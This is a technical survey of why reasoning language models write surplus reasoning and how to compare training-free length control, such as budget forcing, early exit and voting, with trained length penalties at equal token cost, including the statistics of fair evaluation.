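# Training-free length control as a baseline for trained length penalties in reasoning models

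## Why reasoning models write more than they need, and two ways to shorten them

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. It produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token takes computing time, so longer responses are slower and more expensive. OpenAI's o1 popularised these models in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1, Alibaba's Qwen3 and many others followed. The long working tends to be worth the expense on hard mathematics and programming problems, but on easier ones much of it does nothing for the answer. Some developers leave the model unchanged and either cut its output short or take a vote over several brief attempts. Others train the model further so that it writes less. Training is more expensive and alters the model, which raises the question of how much it improves on cutting the output.

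A reasoning model's output has two parts: a thinking block, where the model writes its working, and a written solution with the final answer. Special markers open and close the thinking block, and the second is called the closing delimiter. The text inside the block is the reasoning trace. *Dynamic Early Exit in Reasoning Models* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2025) reports that a trace typically contains a restatement of the problem, attempts at one approach or another, and checks of the result, with words like "Wait", "Alternatively" and "Hmm" at the transitions.

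The model normally produces the closing delimiter itself, but whoever runs the model can also append it to the unfinished text. The model then usually answers, because an answer followed that token in training. In a forced answer, someone closes the thinking at a chosen point and tells the model to answer, for instance by adding the words "Final Answer:", as Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues do in *s1* (2025). This doesn't always work, and Yang and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, another Alibaba model, sometimes kept reasoning after the delimiter.

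### How training makes traces long

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek taught a pretrained model to reason. The researchers gave it problems with known answers, sampled 16 responses to each and had a program check the final answers. A response earned reward for a correct answer and for keeping its reasoning inside a designated block. The reward did not depend on the content or length of the reasoning. During training, the model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, went from 15.6% to 77.9% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students, and its responses grew steadily longer. At one point the word "wait" suddenly became common. DeepSeek thinks the model learned to think longer because that solved more problems, which seems right for hard problems. But the company concedes that the finished DeepSeek-R1 still overthinks simple questions.

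Part of the reason may lie in how the algorithm hands out credit. DeepSeek used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which compares each response with the others to the same question. If response i earns reward r_i, its advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 responses are right, and a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in a response using that response's advantage, so in a right response, the step that solved the problem and the third recheck of the answer both get +1.73.

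Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, argue that rechecking spreads this way. They trained a small Qwen model using DeepSeek's approach and found the first sentence in each trace from which a program could extract the right answer. As training went on, checking words became more common both before and after that sentence. Among responses to the same question, the successful ones also repeated their answer more often than the failed ones. Training rewards rechecking that tends to appear in successful responses, whether or not it contributed to their success. The evidence is a correlation in counts of words and repeated answers from one training run, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge simplifications in their derivation. It makes the mechanism plausible but doesn't establish how much of the length the mechanism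 explains.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found a different cause in the same algorithm. GRPO divides each response's contribution by its length, so a wrong response of 10,000 tokens gets a tenth of the per-token penalty of a wrong response of 1,000 tokens. This favours longer responses when the answer is wrong and shorter ones when it is right, so the bias can explain rambling wrong responses but not the rechecking of a right answer. The paper also found "wait" and "aha" in the output of DeepSeek-V3-Base, the pretrained model from which R1-Zero started, so self-correction was present before reinforcement learning, although it became more frequent during it.

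### Overthinking

Take an invented question: a shop sells pens at three for £2, and someone wants the price of twelve. A reasoning trace might run like this:

> Twelve pens make four groups of three. Each group costs £2, so four groups cost £8. Wait, let me check the groups. Twelve divided by three is four, so that's £8. Alternatively, one pen costs two thirds of a pound, and twelve of those come to 24/3, which is £8 again. Hmm, could the offer apply only once? The question doesn't limit it, so the total stays at £8.

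The answer is there after 16 words. The other 53 recheck it three times and change nothing.

The term "overthinking" for this comes from *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024). Asked there for the sum of 2 and 3, QwQ-32B-Preview gave 13 successive solutions. The first took 39 tokens and the whole response 901. On three sets of school and competition mathematics, when a response from that model or from DeepSeek-R1 contained the right answer, the first solution already had it more than 92% of the time. On one set, both models also produced more solutions for the easier problems than for the harder ones. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) reports that five newer models still generate 41–52% of their reasoning tokens after first reaching their final answer.

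Researchers define surplus text in different ways. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) counts everything after the first correct answer as overthinking, which takes an answer key to identify. It calls the surplus verbose if the answer stays right and harmful if later reasoning overturns it. Slack is narrower and can be identified without a key. It consists of the thinking tokens written after the point from which every forced answer equals the trace's own final answer, right or wrong. In the pens trace, slack probably starts a little before the first "£8", since a model stopped after "Each group costs £2" could likely finish the sum. Removing slack leaves the answer unchanged by definition, while removing harmful overthinking would improve it.

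Some rechecking is useful. Muennighoff and colleagues show a trace in which the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then rereads the question and finds the third. Anyone reading the finished trace can see which checks caught an error and which only confirmed the result, but a rule that acts while the model is still writing has to do so without that information.

The surplus doesn't always come at the end, either. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems* (2026) found that on such problems, models seldom wrote much after reaching the correct answer, but self-verification took up a substantial part of the trace. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) sort the surplus into hedging, abandoned approaches, self-contradiction, and computing the same number three or more times. In 960 traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nvidia model on AIME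 problems, wrong traces contained more recomputation than right ones of similar length. Lee and colleagues also found that accuracy fell as traces got longer, and they take this as confirmation that the extra computation is largely unproductive. That doesn't follow, because hard problems produce both longer traces and more wrong answers.

### Changing how the model runs, or changing the model

Zhu and Li (2025), in *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models*, divide the remedies into training-free and training-based ones. Their training-free group is broad, and takes in prompts that ask for brevity and even the merging of two models' weights. Four of the methods need only control over how the model generates its text:

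- Budget forcing closes the thinking at a fixed token limit and takes the forced answer. (Muennighoff and colleagues, who coined the term, also use it for the reverse, where they suppress the delimiter to make the model go on.)
- Early exit closes the thinking when a signal such as confidence or repeated agreement suggests that the answer has settled.
- NoThinking fills in a dummy or empty thinking block, so that the model goes straight to its written solution.
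- Majority voting samples several responses to one question and returns the most common answer.

Budget forcing, early exit and NoThinking each work on a single response. If that response starts from a misconception, it can recover only by correcting itself, as *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (Hariri, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out. A vote can draw on other attempts that started differently, but the model has to generate all of them.

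The other route changes the weights. A length penalty is a term in the reinforcement-learning reward that pays less for longer responses. Concise self-training does without one: the developer samples several responses to each training question, keeps the shortest correct one and fine-tunes the model on those, as Chen and colleagues did with ten samples per question. In either case the model before this extra training is the base model, and the training-free methods run on it. (Many papers, that of Liu and colleagues among them, use "base model" for the pretrained model before any reinforcement learning. The base model in the present sense is already a reasoning model.)

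Training-free methods are the right baseline because anyone who has the base model can use them. Suppose a model trained with a length penalty keeps the base model's accuracy with half the tokens. If half of the base model's tokens were unnecessary, ending its thinking at the right moment would have saved as many without changing the weights. When cutting short or resampling the base model's reasoning gives the same accuracy for the same number of tokens, the developer gains nothing from the penalty except, perhaps, a model that might be more convenient because it needs no stopping rule at run time.

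Some experiments already compare trained methods with training-free ones. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) compares four trained methods with early exit and NoThinking, both of which run on the base model without fine-tuning. The results of such comparisons depend a good deal on how the baseline is set up. In *Budget Internalization*, Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026) measured how often the base model Qwen3.5-4B hit various token limits before it finished. On AIME problems with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, it hit the limit every time. Nearly all of those unfinished responses are wrong if scored as they stand, so a model trained to finish within the limit has a large advantage just because it finishes. Zavidnyi and colleagues therefore also end the base model's thinking at the limit and score the answer it is then forced to give, which makes the comparison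 much fairer.

Length also needs to be measured carefully. Zhu and Li define the usual measure, the number of inference tokens, as the average number of output tokens in a model's response. This works when the model generates one response and discards nothing. Total tokens is a stricter measure that counts every token generated for a question, including trial answers, discarded samples and the final answer. A vote over five responses of 1,000 tokens each uses 5,000 tokens, even if the user sees only one answer. The written solution counts too, because a model with an empty thinking block may do its working there.

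### What training might teach

If a trained model beats the base model at equal total tokens, there are three candidates for what it has learned. Each can shorten the output at equal accuracy, so we can't distinguish them by a lower token count.

A model trained with a length penalty may have learned to stop sooner. On the pens question, it would write the same first two sentences as the base model and then end its reasoning. It would leave out only unnecessary text, so a good early-exit rule on the base model should produce nearly the same result.

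The trained model may instead reason in fewer steps. Its trace might read "four threes, 4 × £2 = £8", or on a harder problem go directly to the approach that the base model tries third. Cutting the base model's trace can't reproduce this, because the trace doesn't contain the shorter derivation. For the graph problems, where most of the excess is checking done before the model reaches the answer, reasoning in fewer steps would save more than stopping earlier. Zavidnyi and colleagues draw the same distinction when they ask whether a token limit in training teaches a model only to stop early or compresses the reasoning it needs.

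The third possibility is that the trained model answers better from less reasoning. Suppose we stop both models' thinking after "Twelve pens make four groups of three" and force them to answer. If the base model answers £12 and the trained model gives the correct answer, £8, the trained model has made better use of the same reasoning.

That last effect is easy to confuse with mere consistency. A model can score higher on single attempts because it now gives reliably an answer that it used to give now and then, and pass@k helps to expose this. It is the share of questions for which at least one of k samples is correct. Zhu and Li give the version that researchers estimate in practice: generate n responses to a question, c of them correct, and ask how likely k responses drawn at random are to include a correct one. That probability is

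1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With one correct response in eight, a single draw succeeds 12.5% of the time and a draw of four succeeds 50% of the time.

Pass@k can't be used to answer questions, because identifying the correct sample requires an answer key. Majority voting doesn't use a key, and it would get that same question wrong if any two of the seven wrong responses agreed. Pass@k measures how many questions a model answers correctly at least once in k samples. If a trained model leads the base model at pass@1 but not at pass@8, training has made correct answers more frequent without increasing the number of questions the model can solve within eight samples.

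## How to compare methods fairly at equal token cost

A trained model will rarely use the same number of tokens as the base model did in any setting already tested, so comparing them at equal total tokens requires the base model's accuracy over a range of token counts.

### The accuracy-token curve

A fair comparison applies training-free length control to the exact model from which the penalised training began. With any other starting model, a gap between it and the trained model might have existed before training. *Just Enough Thinking* (Xiang, Blagden et al., 2025), for example, compares its penalised model with public checkpoints, at least one of which came from a different base model of the same size.

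The evaluator runs the base model under several token limits, forces an answer wherever a limit interrupts the thinking, and plots accuracy against mean total tokens. The result is the accuracy-token curve. For early exit the evaluator varies the stopping threshold, and for voting the number of samples. Hariri and colleagues define a closely related curve,

G(B) = E[U(x, o_B(x))]

where o_B(x) is the method's output for question x within budget B, U is its score (1 if right, 0 if wrong), and the average runs over questions and over the model's random sampling. They add that G need not rise everywhere.

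Their axis shows the token budget each method is allowed, but a model can leave most of that budget unused. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with responses capped at about 8,000 tokens, then tested it on AIME with a limit of 64,000. It used 6,220 tokens on average, while the base model used 27,320. Both ran "at 64K", but the base model's responses were more than four times as long. To compare methods at equal token use, the axis has to show the number of tokens each model generated.

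One long trace can supply the whole curve for budget forcing. Lorup (2026), in *Concise-9B*, generated each trace once and forced an answer after every 2,048 thinking tokens. At budget B, a trace counts as correct if it had already finished with the right answer, or if its latest forced answer by then was right. Budget forcing in use would generate only one of these forced answers, and the rest are needed only for measurement, so its token count should include only that one. For an early-exit rule that reads every forced answer, the token count should include them all.

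The trained model then goes on the same axes as a single point. All the numbers in this example are invented:

| Model and setting | Mean total tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base, thinking cut at 2,000 | 1,900 | 52% |
| Base, thinking cut at 4,000 | 3,400 | 64% |
| Base, thinking cut at 8,000 | 5,400 | 72% |
| Base, no limit | 7,000 | 74% |
| Trained with a length penalty | 4,200 | 71% |

Someone who compared only the last two rows would credit training with saving 40% of the tokens at a loss of three points. But the base model can also run at 4,200 tokens, between the second and third rows. Linear interpolation gives its accuracy there:

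64 + (4,200 − 3,400) / (5,400 − 3,400) × (72 − 64) = 67.2%

At the same token count, the trained model scores 3.8 points above the base model's curve. The base model reaches 71% at about 5,150 tokens, so training saves 950 tokens, or 18%, at equal accuracy. Cutting the base model's thinking short would have saved the other 1,850 tokens with the same three-point loss in accuracy.

An operator can achieve the interpolated point by randomly assigning one of two token limits to each question. Cutting off a random 60% of questions at 4,000 tokens and the rest at 8,000 uses an average of 4,200 tokens per question and gives 67.2% accuracy. A trained model below the line is therefore less accurate than this random mix at the same average token count. If several training-free methods are available, the trained model has to beat the best of them at that token count.

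### Why accuracy divided by tokens misleads

Accuracy per thousand tokens is a poor substitute for the full curve because it can favor short outputs even when many answers are wrong. In the example, the trained model scores 16.9 and the unlimited base model 10.6. The base model cut at 2,000 tokens scores highest, at 27.4, although it gets nearly half the questions wrong. On four-option multiple-choice questions, a program that always prints "A" would get about 25% right with one token each, a far higher ratio than any reasoning model could reach.

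The ratio treats every point of accuracy as if it took the same number of tokens, when the early points take almost none and the last few take thousands. More careful scores reduce this problem but don't remove it. *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a score that gives no credit to a method that does no better than answering directly. Yet for Google's Gemma 4 E4B, a rule with 45.8% accuracy got the top score in mathematics and science, even though full thinking reached 59.0%.

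### What to count

For method m on question i, Nguyen and colleagues add four kinds of generated tokens:

C(m, i) = C_reason + C_answer + C_probe + C_temp

C_reason is the thinking up to where it stops, and C_answer is the written solution that follows. C_probe covers short checks on whether the reasoning is sufficient, such as a request for a confidence score. C_temp covers temporary answers, which a method generates to check for agreement and then discards. Hariri and colleagues also include in a method's token total any warm-up traces it needs and any second model that scores the candidates.

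The answer term can be large because some models keep reasoning after a forced stop. Nguyen and colleagues searched the answers that followed forced stops for stray thinking markers and words such as "wait". For Qwen3.5-4B, they found these in nearly half of the answers after the earliest stops. This figure is rough because the search can mistake an ordinary use of a word like "actually" for continued reasoning.

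The number of tokens that checking adds depends on the length of an answer. One of Lorup's forced answers takes about 48 tokens, and a typical trace on his hard problems has room for about seven of them, which adds 2% to its token count. Nguyen and colleagues report that a programming answer averages about 600 tokens, so seven would add about 25% to a trace of the same length. Because of this overhead, they left methods that need complete temporary answers out of their main coding comparison.

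Counting only generated tokens is also fair only if a check can reuse the model's stored computations for the text so far, known as the KV cache. One stopping rule in Nguyen and colleagues' study originally involved requesting a confidence score in a fresh chat, so the model had to process the whole trace again. They moved the request to the end of the existing trace, which saved computation that a count of generated tokens would not include.

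None of these terms includes the compute used for training. Lorup made Concise-9B from Qwen3.5-9B by concise self-training. In each of two rounds, he drew four samples for each of about 3,000 problems, with up to about 8,000 thinking tokens per sample, or just under 200 million tokens at most over both rounds. Concise-9B saves about 4,000 tokens per question on his test problems, so it could take up to 50,000 questions to offset the sampling alone, without counting the fine-tuning. Compared with a base model with its thinking cut, the saving per question is smaller, so offsetting the sampling takes more questions.

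### Total tokens and waiting time

Suppose five samples of 800, 900, 1,000, 1,100 and 1,200 tokens run in parallel. The user waits roughly as long as the 1,200-token sample takes, but the model generates 5,000 tokens in total. A single trace of 4,000 tokens uses fewer tokens but takes over three times as long. Because parallel sampling reduces waiting time without reducing token use, a study that reports only waiting time makes voting look more efficient than it is.

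Early exit and trained brevity can reduce both token count and latency, because the model generates tokens in sequence and these methods shorten the response. The time saved depends on the hardware, the software and how many users' requests the server handles together. Nguyen and colleagues report tokens for that reason, and concede that their counts don't establish savings in time, memory or energy. Hariri and colleagues recommend reporting latency separately, because seconds and tokens can't be meaningfully added.

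### Controls, and the errors they prevent

Forcing an answer at the cut, so that the base model doesn't lose marks merely for being unfinished, can have an enormous effect. With a limit of about 4,000 tokens, forced answers raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 56.2 points on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, as Zavidnyi and colleagues found. The gain was 14.5 points on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench and 8.9 on AIME. On the science questions, then, a model could appear to gain more than 50 points from training that had taught it only to stop and answer. (Xiang and colleagues enforced their budgets with a bare cap on generated tokens.)

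Stopping thresholds need tuning on data separate from the test questions. An evaluator who tries twenty thresholds on the test questions and reports the best one has partly fitted the rule to those questions, which makes the baseline look too strong. A developer who picks the best of several training checkpoints by test score makes the same mistake in favour of training. Lorup chose one of his rules on one set of problems, then registered the rule and the criterion for success before generating any of its checks on another set.

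A model trained with a length penalty has also had more reinforcement learning than its base model, and the extra training may have improved its accuracy. A fair comparison therefore needs a control model that gets the same reinforcement learning without the penalty. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B with an 8,000-token cap, once with an ordinary reward for correct answers and once with an added penalty for responses that came within 512 tokens of the cap. At that limit, without forced answers, the base model scored 9.2% on AIME, the model trained with the penalty scored 44.2%, and the model trained without it scored 50.4%. With only 60 problems, the gap between the two trained models could easily be noise, but there is no sign that the penalty helped.

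In these runs, a response that reached the cap without an answer received no reward, and this alone made the model much briefer. To isolate the effect of rewarding brevity, the control's cap has to be high enough that responses rarely reach it during training. For concise self-training, a comparable control would fine-tune the model on its own correct samples without selecting the short ones.

Testing only at the training budget can hide a loss in accuracy at higher token limits. Across three training runs, Zavidnyi and colleagues' model with the 8,000-token cap beat the base model on AIME by an average of 42.4 points at 8,000 tokens but trailed it by 24.6 at 64,000. The trained model stopped long before the higher limit, so the two models didn't use equal numbers of tokens there. The result does show that raising the limit can't bring the trained model up to the accuracy that the base model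 reaches with longer reasoning. A comparison at equal total tokens would set one long base-model trace against a vote over about four of the trained model's responses.

Including tasks outside mathematics helps show whether a method's results hold beyond competition problems. On GPQA-Diamond at the 64,000 limit, the same kind of model trailed its base by only 2.2 points while averaging 4,560 tokens, compared with the base model's 11,150. On LiveCodeBench it trailed by 1.0 point with less than a quarter of the tokens. Testing only on AIME would have made training look far more damaging than it was on these tasks. For early exit, testing only on mathematics would have the opposite bias, because the rules that Nguyen and colleagues tested were generally more efficient in mathematics and science than in programming or factual questions.

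### How many problems a comparison needs

One year's AIME supplies 30 problems, and many papers report differences of a few points on it. If a model answers each problem once and gets a share p of n problems right, the standard error of its accuracy is

√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.7 × 0.3 / 30) = 0.084

for a model at 70%, or 8.4 points. The difference between two such models, treated as independent, has a standard error of √2 × 8.4 = 11.8 points, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or 23 points, to either side. A two-point difference is less than one problem.

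Sampling each problem many times helps less than one might hope. The variance of the measured accuracy has two parts:

SE² = V_questions / n + V_answers / (nK)

V_questions is the variance in the model's solve rate across problems, V_answers is the average variance among its answers to the same problem, and K is the number of answers per problem. Raising K reduces only the contribution from V_answers. With 16 answers to each of 60 AIME problems, one of Zavidnyi and colleagues' trained models scored 56.5%, with a 95% interval of ±10.0 points. Treating the 960 answers as independent problems would wrongly narrow the interval to ±3.1. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons, warns that standard errors can more than triple when they account for repeated sampling.

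Pairing the results by question helps more. Both models answer the same n questions, and the evaluator takes the difference in score on each question before averaging, as *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends. A question that both models get wrong then adds nothing to the noise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these differences divided by √n. If each model answers each question once and the two have equal accuracy, this is √(D/n), where D is the share of questions that only one model gets right. With 30 questions and D at 20%, the standard error is 8.2 points, compared with 11.8 without pairing.

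That is still four times the difference in question. For an observed two-point difference to be distinguishable from noise, the standard error must be at most about 1.02 points. This requires about 1,900 paired questions at the same rate of disagreement, or about 4,000 without pairing. Sampling each question repeatedly lowers the requirement, but only up to a point. Even if an evaluator sampled enough to leave only real differences between the models, and these varied across problems with a standard deviation of 15 points, thirty problems would still leave an interval of ±5.4 points.

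All these intervals rely on the central limit theorem, and *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* argues that such intervals usually understate uncertainty dramatically on small benchmarks. Zavidnyi and colleagues report an extreme case, an AIME accuracy of 0.0 ± 0.0 for the base model under a 2,000-token limit. The model failed all 60 problems, so the estimated variance was zero. Yet a model that solves nearly 5% of such problems would have about a one-in-twenty chance of failing all 60.

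The bootstrap, a common alternative, draws a new set of questions at random from the original set, with repeats allowed, and recomputes the result. Repeating this thousands of times shows how much the result varies. Lorup used 10,000 draws for his 95% intervals. When the result is a distance from the accuracy-token curve, each draw requires rebuilding the curve and interpolating again, because the baseline is also an estimate. More generally, Hariri and colleagues point out that resampling an already aggregated score can make the interval too narrow.

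Claims that training preserves accuracy need an equivalence test. Failing to find a significant difference doesn't show that accuracy is equal, because a small study can miss a real difference. The test starts with a margin, such as ±2 points, and checks whether the data rule out the trained model being better or worse by at least that much. The claim passes if the 90% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely within the margin.

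Lorup's results show how much the number of problems affects whether a comparison is conclusive. On 8,983 problems, Concise-9B scored 82.0% and its base model 82.2%, and the two are equivalent within ±1 point. On the 279 competition problems among them, Concise-9B got three more right than the base model, with a 95% interval from 10 fewer to 16 more (−3.6 to +5.7 points). The competition result is inconclusive because it shows no significant difference but does not establish equivalence either, even within ±3 points.

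An evaluator who picks the margin after seeing the results can always find one that passes. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) fixes its margins in advance and also compares two sets of samples from the same model, where any apparent difference must be noise. For his main comparisons, Lorup reports the smallest of three margins that passes. This is weaker than committing to one margin, but it hardly matters at ±1 point on nearly 9,000 problems.

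Resampling questions doesn't measure how much results vary between training runs. Zavidnyi and colleagues trained with three random seeds for their main AIME comparison and once for everything else. Lorup ran each round of training once, so his narrow intervals apply to one trained model, and another run of the same recipe might score outside them.

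## Cutting the reasoning at a fixed budget

Budget forcing is the simplest way to plot the base model's accuracy-token curve, because the evaluator varies only a token limit. The limit doesn't depend on what the model has written, so it can fall one line before the answer or thousands of tokens after it. This makes budget forcing a weak baseline on some tasks, though it is surprisingly strong on others.

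### The procedure

To cap the thinking, Muennighoff and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Let the model think, and count the tokens it writes in the thinking block.
2. If the model closes the block before the limit, leave the response alone.
3. If the count reaches the limit, append the closing delimiter.
4. Add an answer cue such as "Final Answer:" (optional in their version) and let the model write its answer.

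They also lengthen traces by replacing the model's own delimiter with "Wait", though the gain flattens out after about six such continuations.

In *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026), a small program counts tokens as the model generates them. When the count reaches the limit, the program sets the score of every token except the closing delimiter to minus infinity, so the model can only produce that delimiter. The program has to start counting at the first generated token because the prompt template already includes the marker that opens the thinking block, and the model never generates it.

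An operator who can't intervene during generation can use two requests, as in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025). The first request limits the length of the response. If the response reaches that limit, the operator sends the unfinished text back in a second request with the delimiter and cue appended. For programming tasks, the cue is the marker that opens a code block, so that the model starts writing code at once.

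The operator also has to decide how many tokens to allow for the answer. Zavidnyi and colleagues allow 120 tokens on AIME, 16 on the multiple-choice questions of GPQA-Diamond and 1,024 on the programming problems of LiveCodeBench.

Telling the model its limit in words is easier but works badly. When Muennighoff and colleagues put a token limit in the prompt, their model kept to it in two of five test runs, compared with five of five with budget forcing. Zavidnyi and colleagues opened Qwen3.5-4B's thinking with a sentence setting a budget of about 4,000 tokens, but the model's average AIME response fell only from 27,300 tokens to 23,400.

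### Hard truncation

Hard truncation stops the model at the limit and scores an unfinished response as wrong. It uses the same traces as budget forcing but does not prompt the model for an answer, and the two methods can give very different results.

Suppose a model attempts ten questions under a limit of 4,000 thinking tokens. It finishes two in time and gets both right. The limit interrupts the other eight, and five of the eight forced answers are right.

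| Scoring | Finished traces | Interrupted traces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard truncation | 2 of 2 right | 0 of 8, by rule | 20% |
| Budget forcing | 2 of 2 right | 5 of 8 right | 70% |

The gap is the share of traces that the limit interrupts, multiplied by the accuracy of the forced answers on those traces. Here that is 80% × 62.5%, or 50 percentage points.

The formula helps explain why forced answers raised Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy so unevenly, by 56 points on GPQA-Diamond and only 9 on AIME. At a limit of about 4,000 tokens, at least 95% of responses were unfinished on GPQA-Diamond, AIME and LiveCodeBench. Dividing each gain by the share of unfinished responses suggests forced answers were right about 59% of the time on GPQA-Diamond, 15% on LiveCodeBench and 9% on AIME. After 4,000 tokens, the model could often choose the right option on a science question, but it had seldom got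 far enough on an AIME problem to answer correctly.

Forcing an answer can improve accuracy even when the token limit is generous. At about 64,000 tokens, 45% of Qwen3.5-4B's LiveCodeBench responses were still unfinished, and forcing an answer raised its accuracy from 44.4% to 54.3%.

A test of forced answers should give the forced and truncated conditions the same total token allowance. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) reports a preregistered test in which budget forcing reduced unfinished responses and produced more readable answers in 9 of 12 combinations of model and task. But truncated responses had 512 tokens in total, while forced ones had 512 for thinking plus 1,500 for the answer. As the paper acknowledges, the result therefore supports only the combined change of forcing an answer and allowing more tokens. Zavidnyi and colleagues avoid this problem by adding the answer allowance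 to the hard limit too, so both conditions could use up to 4,216 tokens on AIME.

### One limit for all questions, or one for each

Evaluators usually set one global token limit for all questions. To compare budget forcing with a method that has no limit of its own, they can run that method first and set the limit near its average token use. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* matches ordinary thinking to NoThinking in this way.

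A global limit tends to cut hard traces too early while leaving unneeded tokens in easy ones. In an invented example, the base model settles on its answer to an easy question after 1,000 tokens but writes 3,000. On a hard question, it needs 7,000 tokens and writes 8,000. A limit of 4,000 doesn't shorten the easy trace and stops the hard one too soon, so the model uses 7,000 tokens and gets one question right. Raising the limit to 7,000 gets both right with 10,000 tokens, while separate limits of 1,000 and 7,000 would get both right with 8,000.

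*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026) reports that an unpruned 14-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on the 2025 AIME fell from 54.2% to 25.0% with a 4,096-token limit. No single limit suited all the models in the study, and the paper calls the need to estimate each problem's difficulty a major practical drawback of forced answers.

One way to set a limit for each question is to keep a fixed fraction of the model's full trace, as *Mid-Think* (2026) does to draw its accuracy curve. This is useful for measurement but can't save tokens, because the cutoff depends on the length of the full trace, which the model has to generate first.

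*Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (Lin, Fu and colleagues, 2025) takes its token limits from the method it tests, steering, which shortens reasoning by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations as it generates each token. The vector comes from comparing the activations behind short and long traces, and the weights don't change. For each question, Lin, Fu and colleagues sample eight steered responses and use their average length as the unsteered model's limit. If steered responses average 900 tokens on one problem and 6,000 on another, the baseline stops at 900 and 6,000.

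Lin and colleagues point out that average length is a rough guide to difficulty. The baseline therefore stops early on easy questions and late on hard ones, which makes it stronger than a global limit with the same average. It also uses information that budget forcing alone would not provide, because the limits come from running the steered model on each question. This version could not save tokens in deployment, but it makes the test more demanding.

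Averaged over models and tasks, steering was 8.2 points more accurate than the budget-forcing baseline at the weakest setting and 11.4 points more accurate at the strongest. The comparison is slightly unfair to budget forcing because the unsteered model leaves part of its budget unused whenever it finishes early, but this seems unlikely to explain a gap of this size.

The same design would work well for a model trained with a length penalty. The evaluator would limit the base model on each question to the trained model's average length for that question. If the trained model beats the base model under a global limit but only ties with it under these individual limits, its advantage probably comes from using fewer tokens on easy questions, and its reasoning at a given length may be no better. If it also wins under the individual limits, it must be doing something else. It might write shorter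 steps, but the results from Lin and colleagues suggest that steering can achieve that without training, so a win over budget forcing doesn't by itself justify the penalty.

### Models that go on reasoning in the answer

Inserting the closing delimiter doesn't always end the reasoning. *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) describes two failures that appeared when Nvidia capped its model's thinking. Sometimes the model made up for the lost thinking by writing a longer final answer. At other times it wrote the closing delimiter again partway through the answer, as if the forced one had not been there. Nvidia eliminated the longer answers by adding truncated traces to the training data, which a training-free baseline can't do.

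The problem can be severe in small models. Tarunokusumo and Cunha (2025), in *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on long traces and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They allowed 256 tokens per round of thinking and 512 for the answer. Even after the answer cue, the model sometimes kept correcting itself until it ran out of tokens mid-sentence. The share of incomplete responses was 75.02% with one round of thinking and rose to 85.28% with sixteen. These figures overstate how often the final answer itself was incomplete, because they also count responses in which the limit interrupted a round of thinking.

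A short answer allowance prevents this extra reasoning, but a model that starts to reason anyway will be marked wrong. Lin and colleagues allow 10 tokens after a cue that opens the box for the final answer. That is enough for a number or an option letter but would cut off almost any program, so they left budget forcing out of their coding comparison. A longer allowance leaves room for the extra reasoning, which then counts towards total tokens.

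A forced answer may also fail to use everything in the trace. In *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget*, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of seven reasoning models at 1,500 tokens on multiple-choice questions. On the interrupted traces, the models' forced answers were right 56.4% of the time. Jev, a model that scores the options without writing any text, read the same traces and was right 64.8% of the time. It's hard to know how much of the difference came from the traces, because Jev may simply have known more of the answers. Across the full set of questions, Jev got 68.0% right without seeing any reasoning, while the reasoning models got 53.4% when made to answer immediately.

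### Can a cut trace be worse than none?

Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026), in *Broken Chains*, report that it can. They ran GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 on AIME problems, either with ordinary reasoning or with an instruction to output only the answer. For each model and condition, they measured how many tokens the model used without a limit, then allowed it 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of that number.

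With a 50% budget, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 53% of the problems right with no reasoning and 17% with cut reasoning. With a 30% budget, the scores were 47% and 7%. Gemini scored 67% with no reasoning and 17% with reasoning cut to a tenth of its length. Grok was the exception, scoring 83% with a tenth of its usual tokens and 97% with 70% of them. Su and colleagues conclude that incomplete reasoning misleads some models, perhaps because the model must answer from premises it has set up but not resolved.

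The paper gives no sample size for this experiment, but its percentages fit a single year's 30 problems. If so, DeepSeek's scores at 50% correspond to 16 and 5 correct answers. The 37-point gap is more than three times its unpaired standard error of about 11.4 points, so it probably isn't noise.

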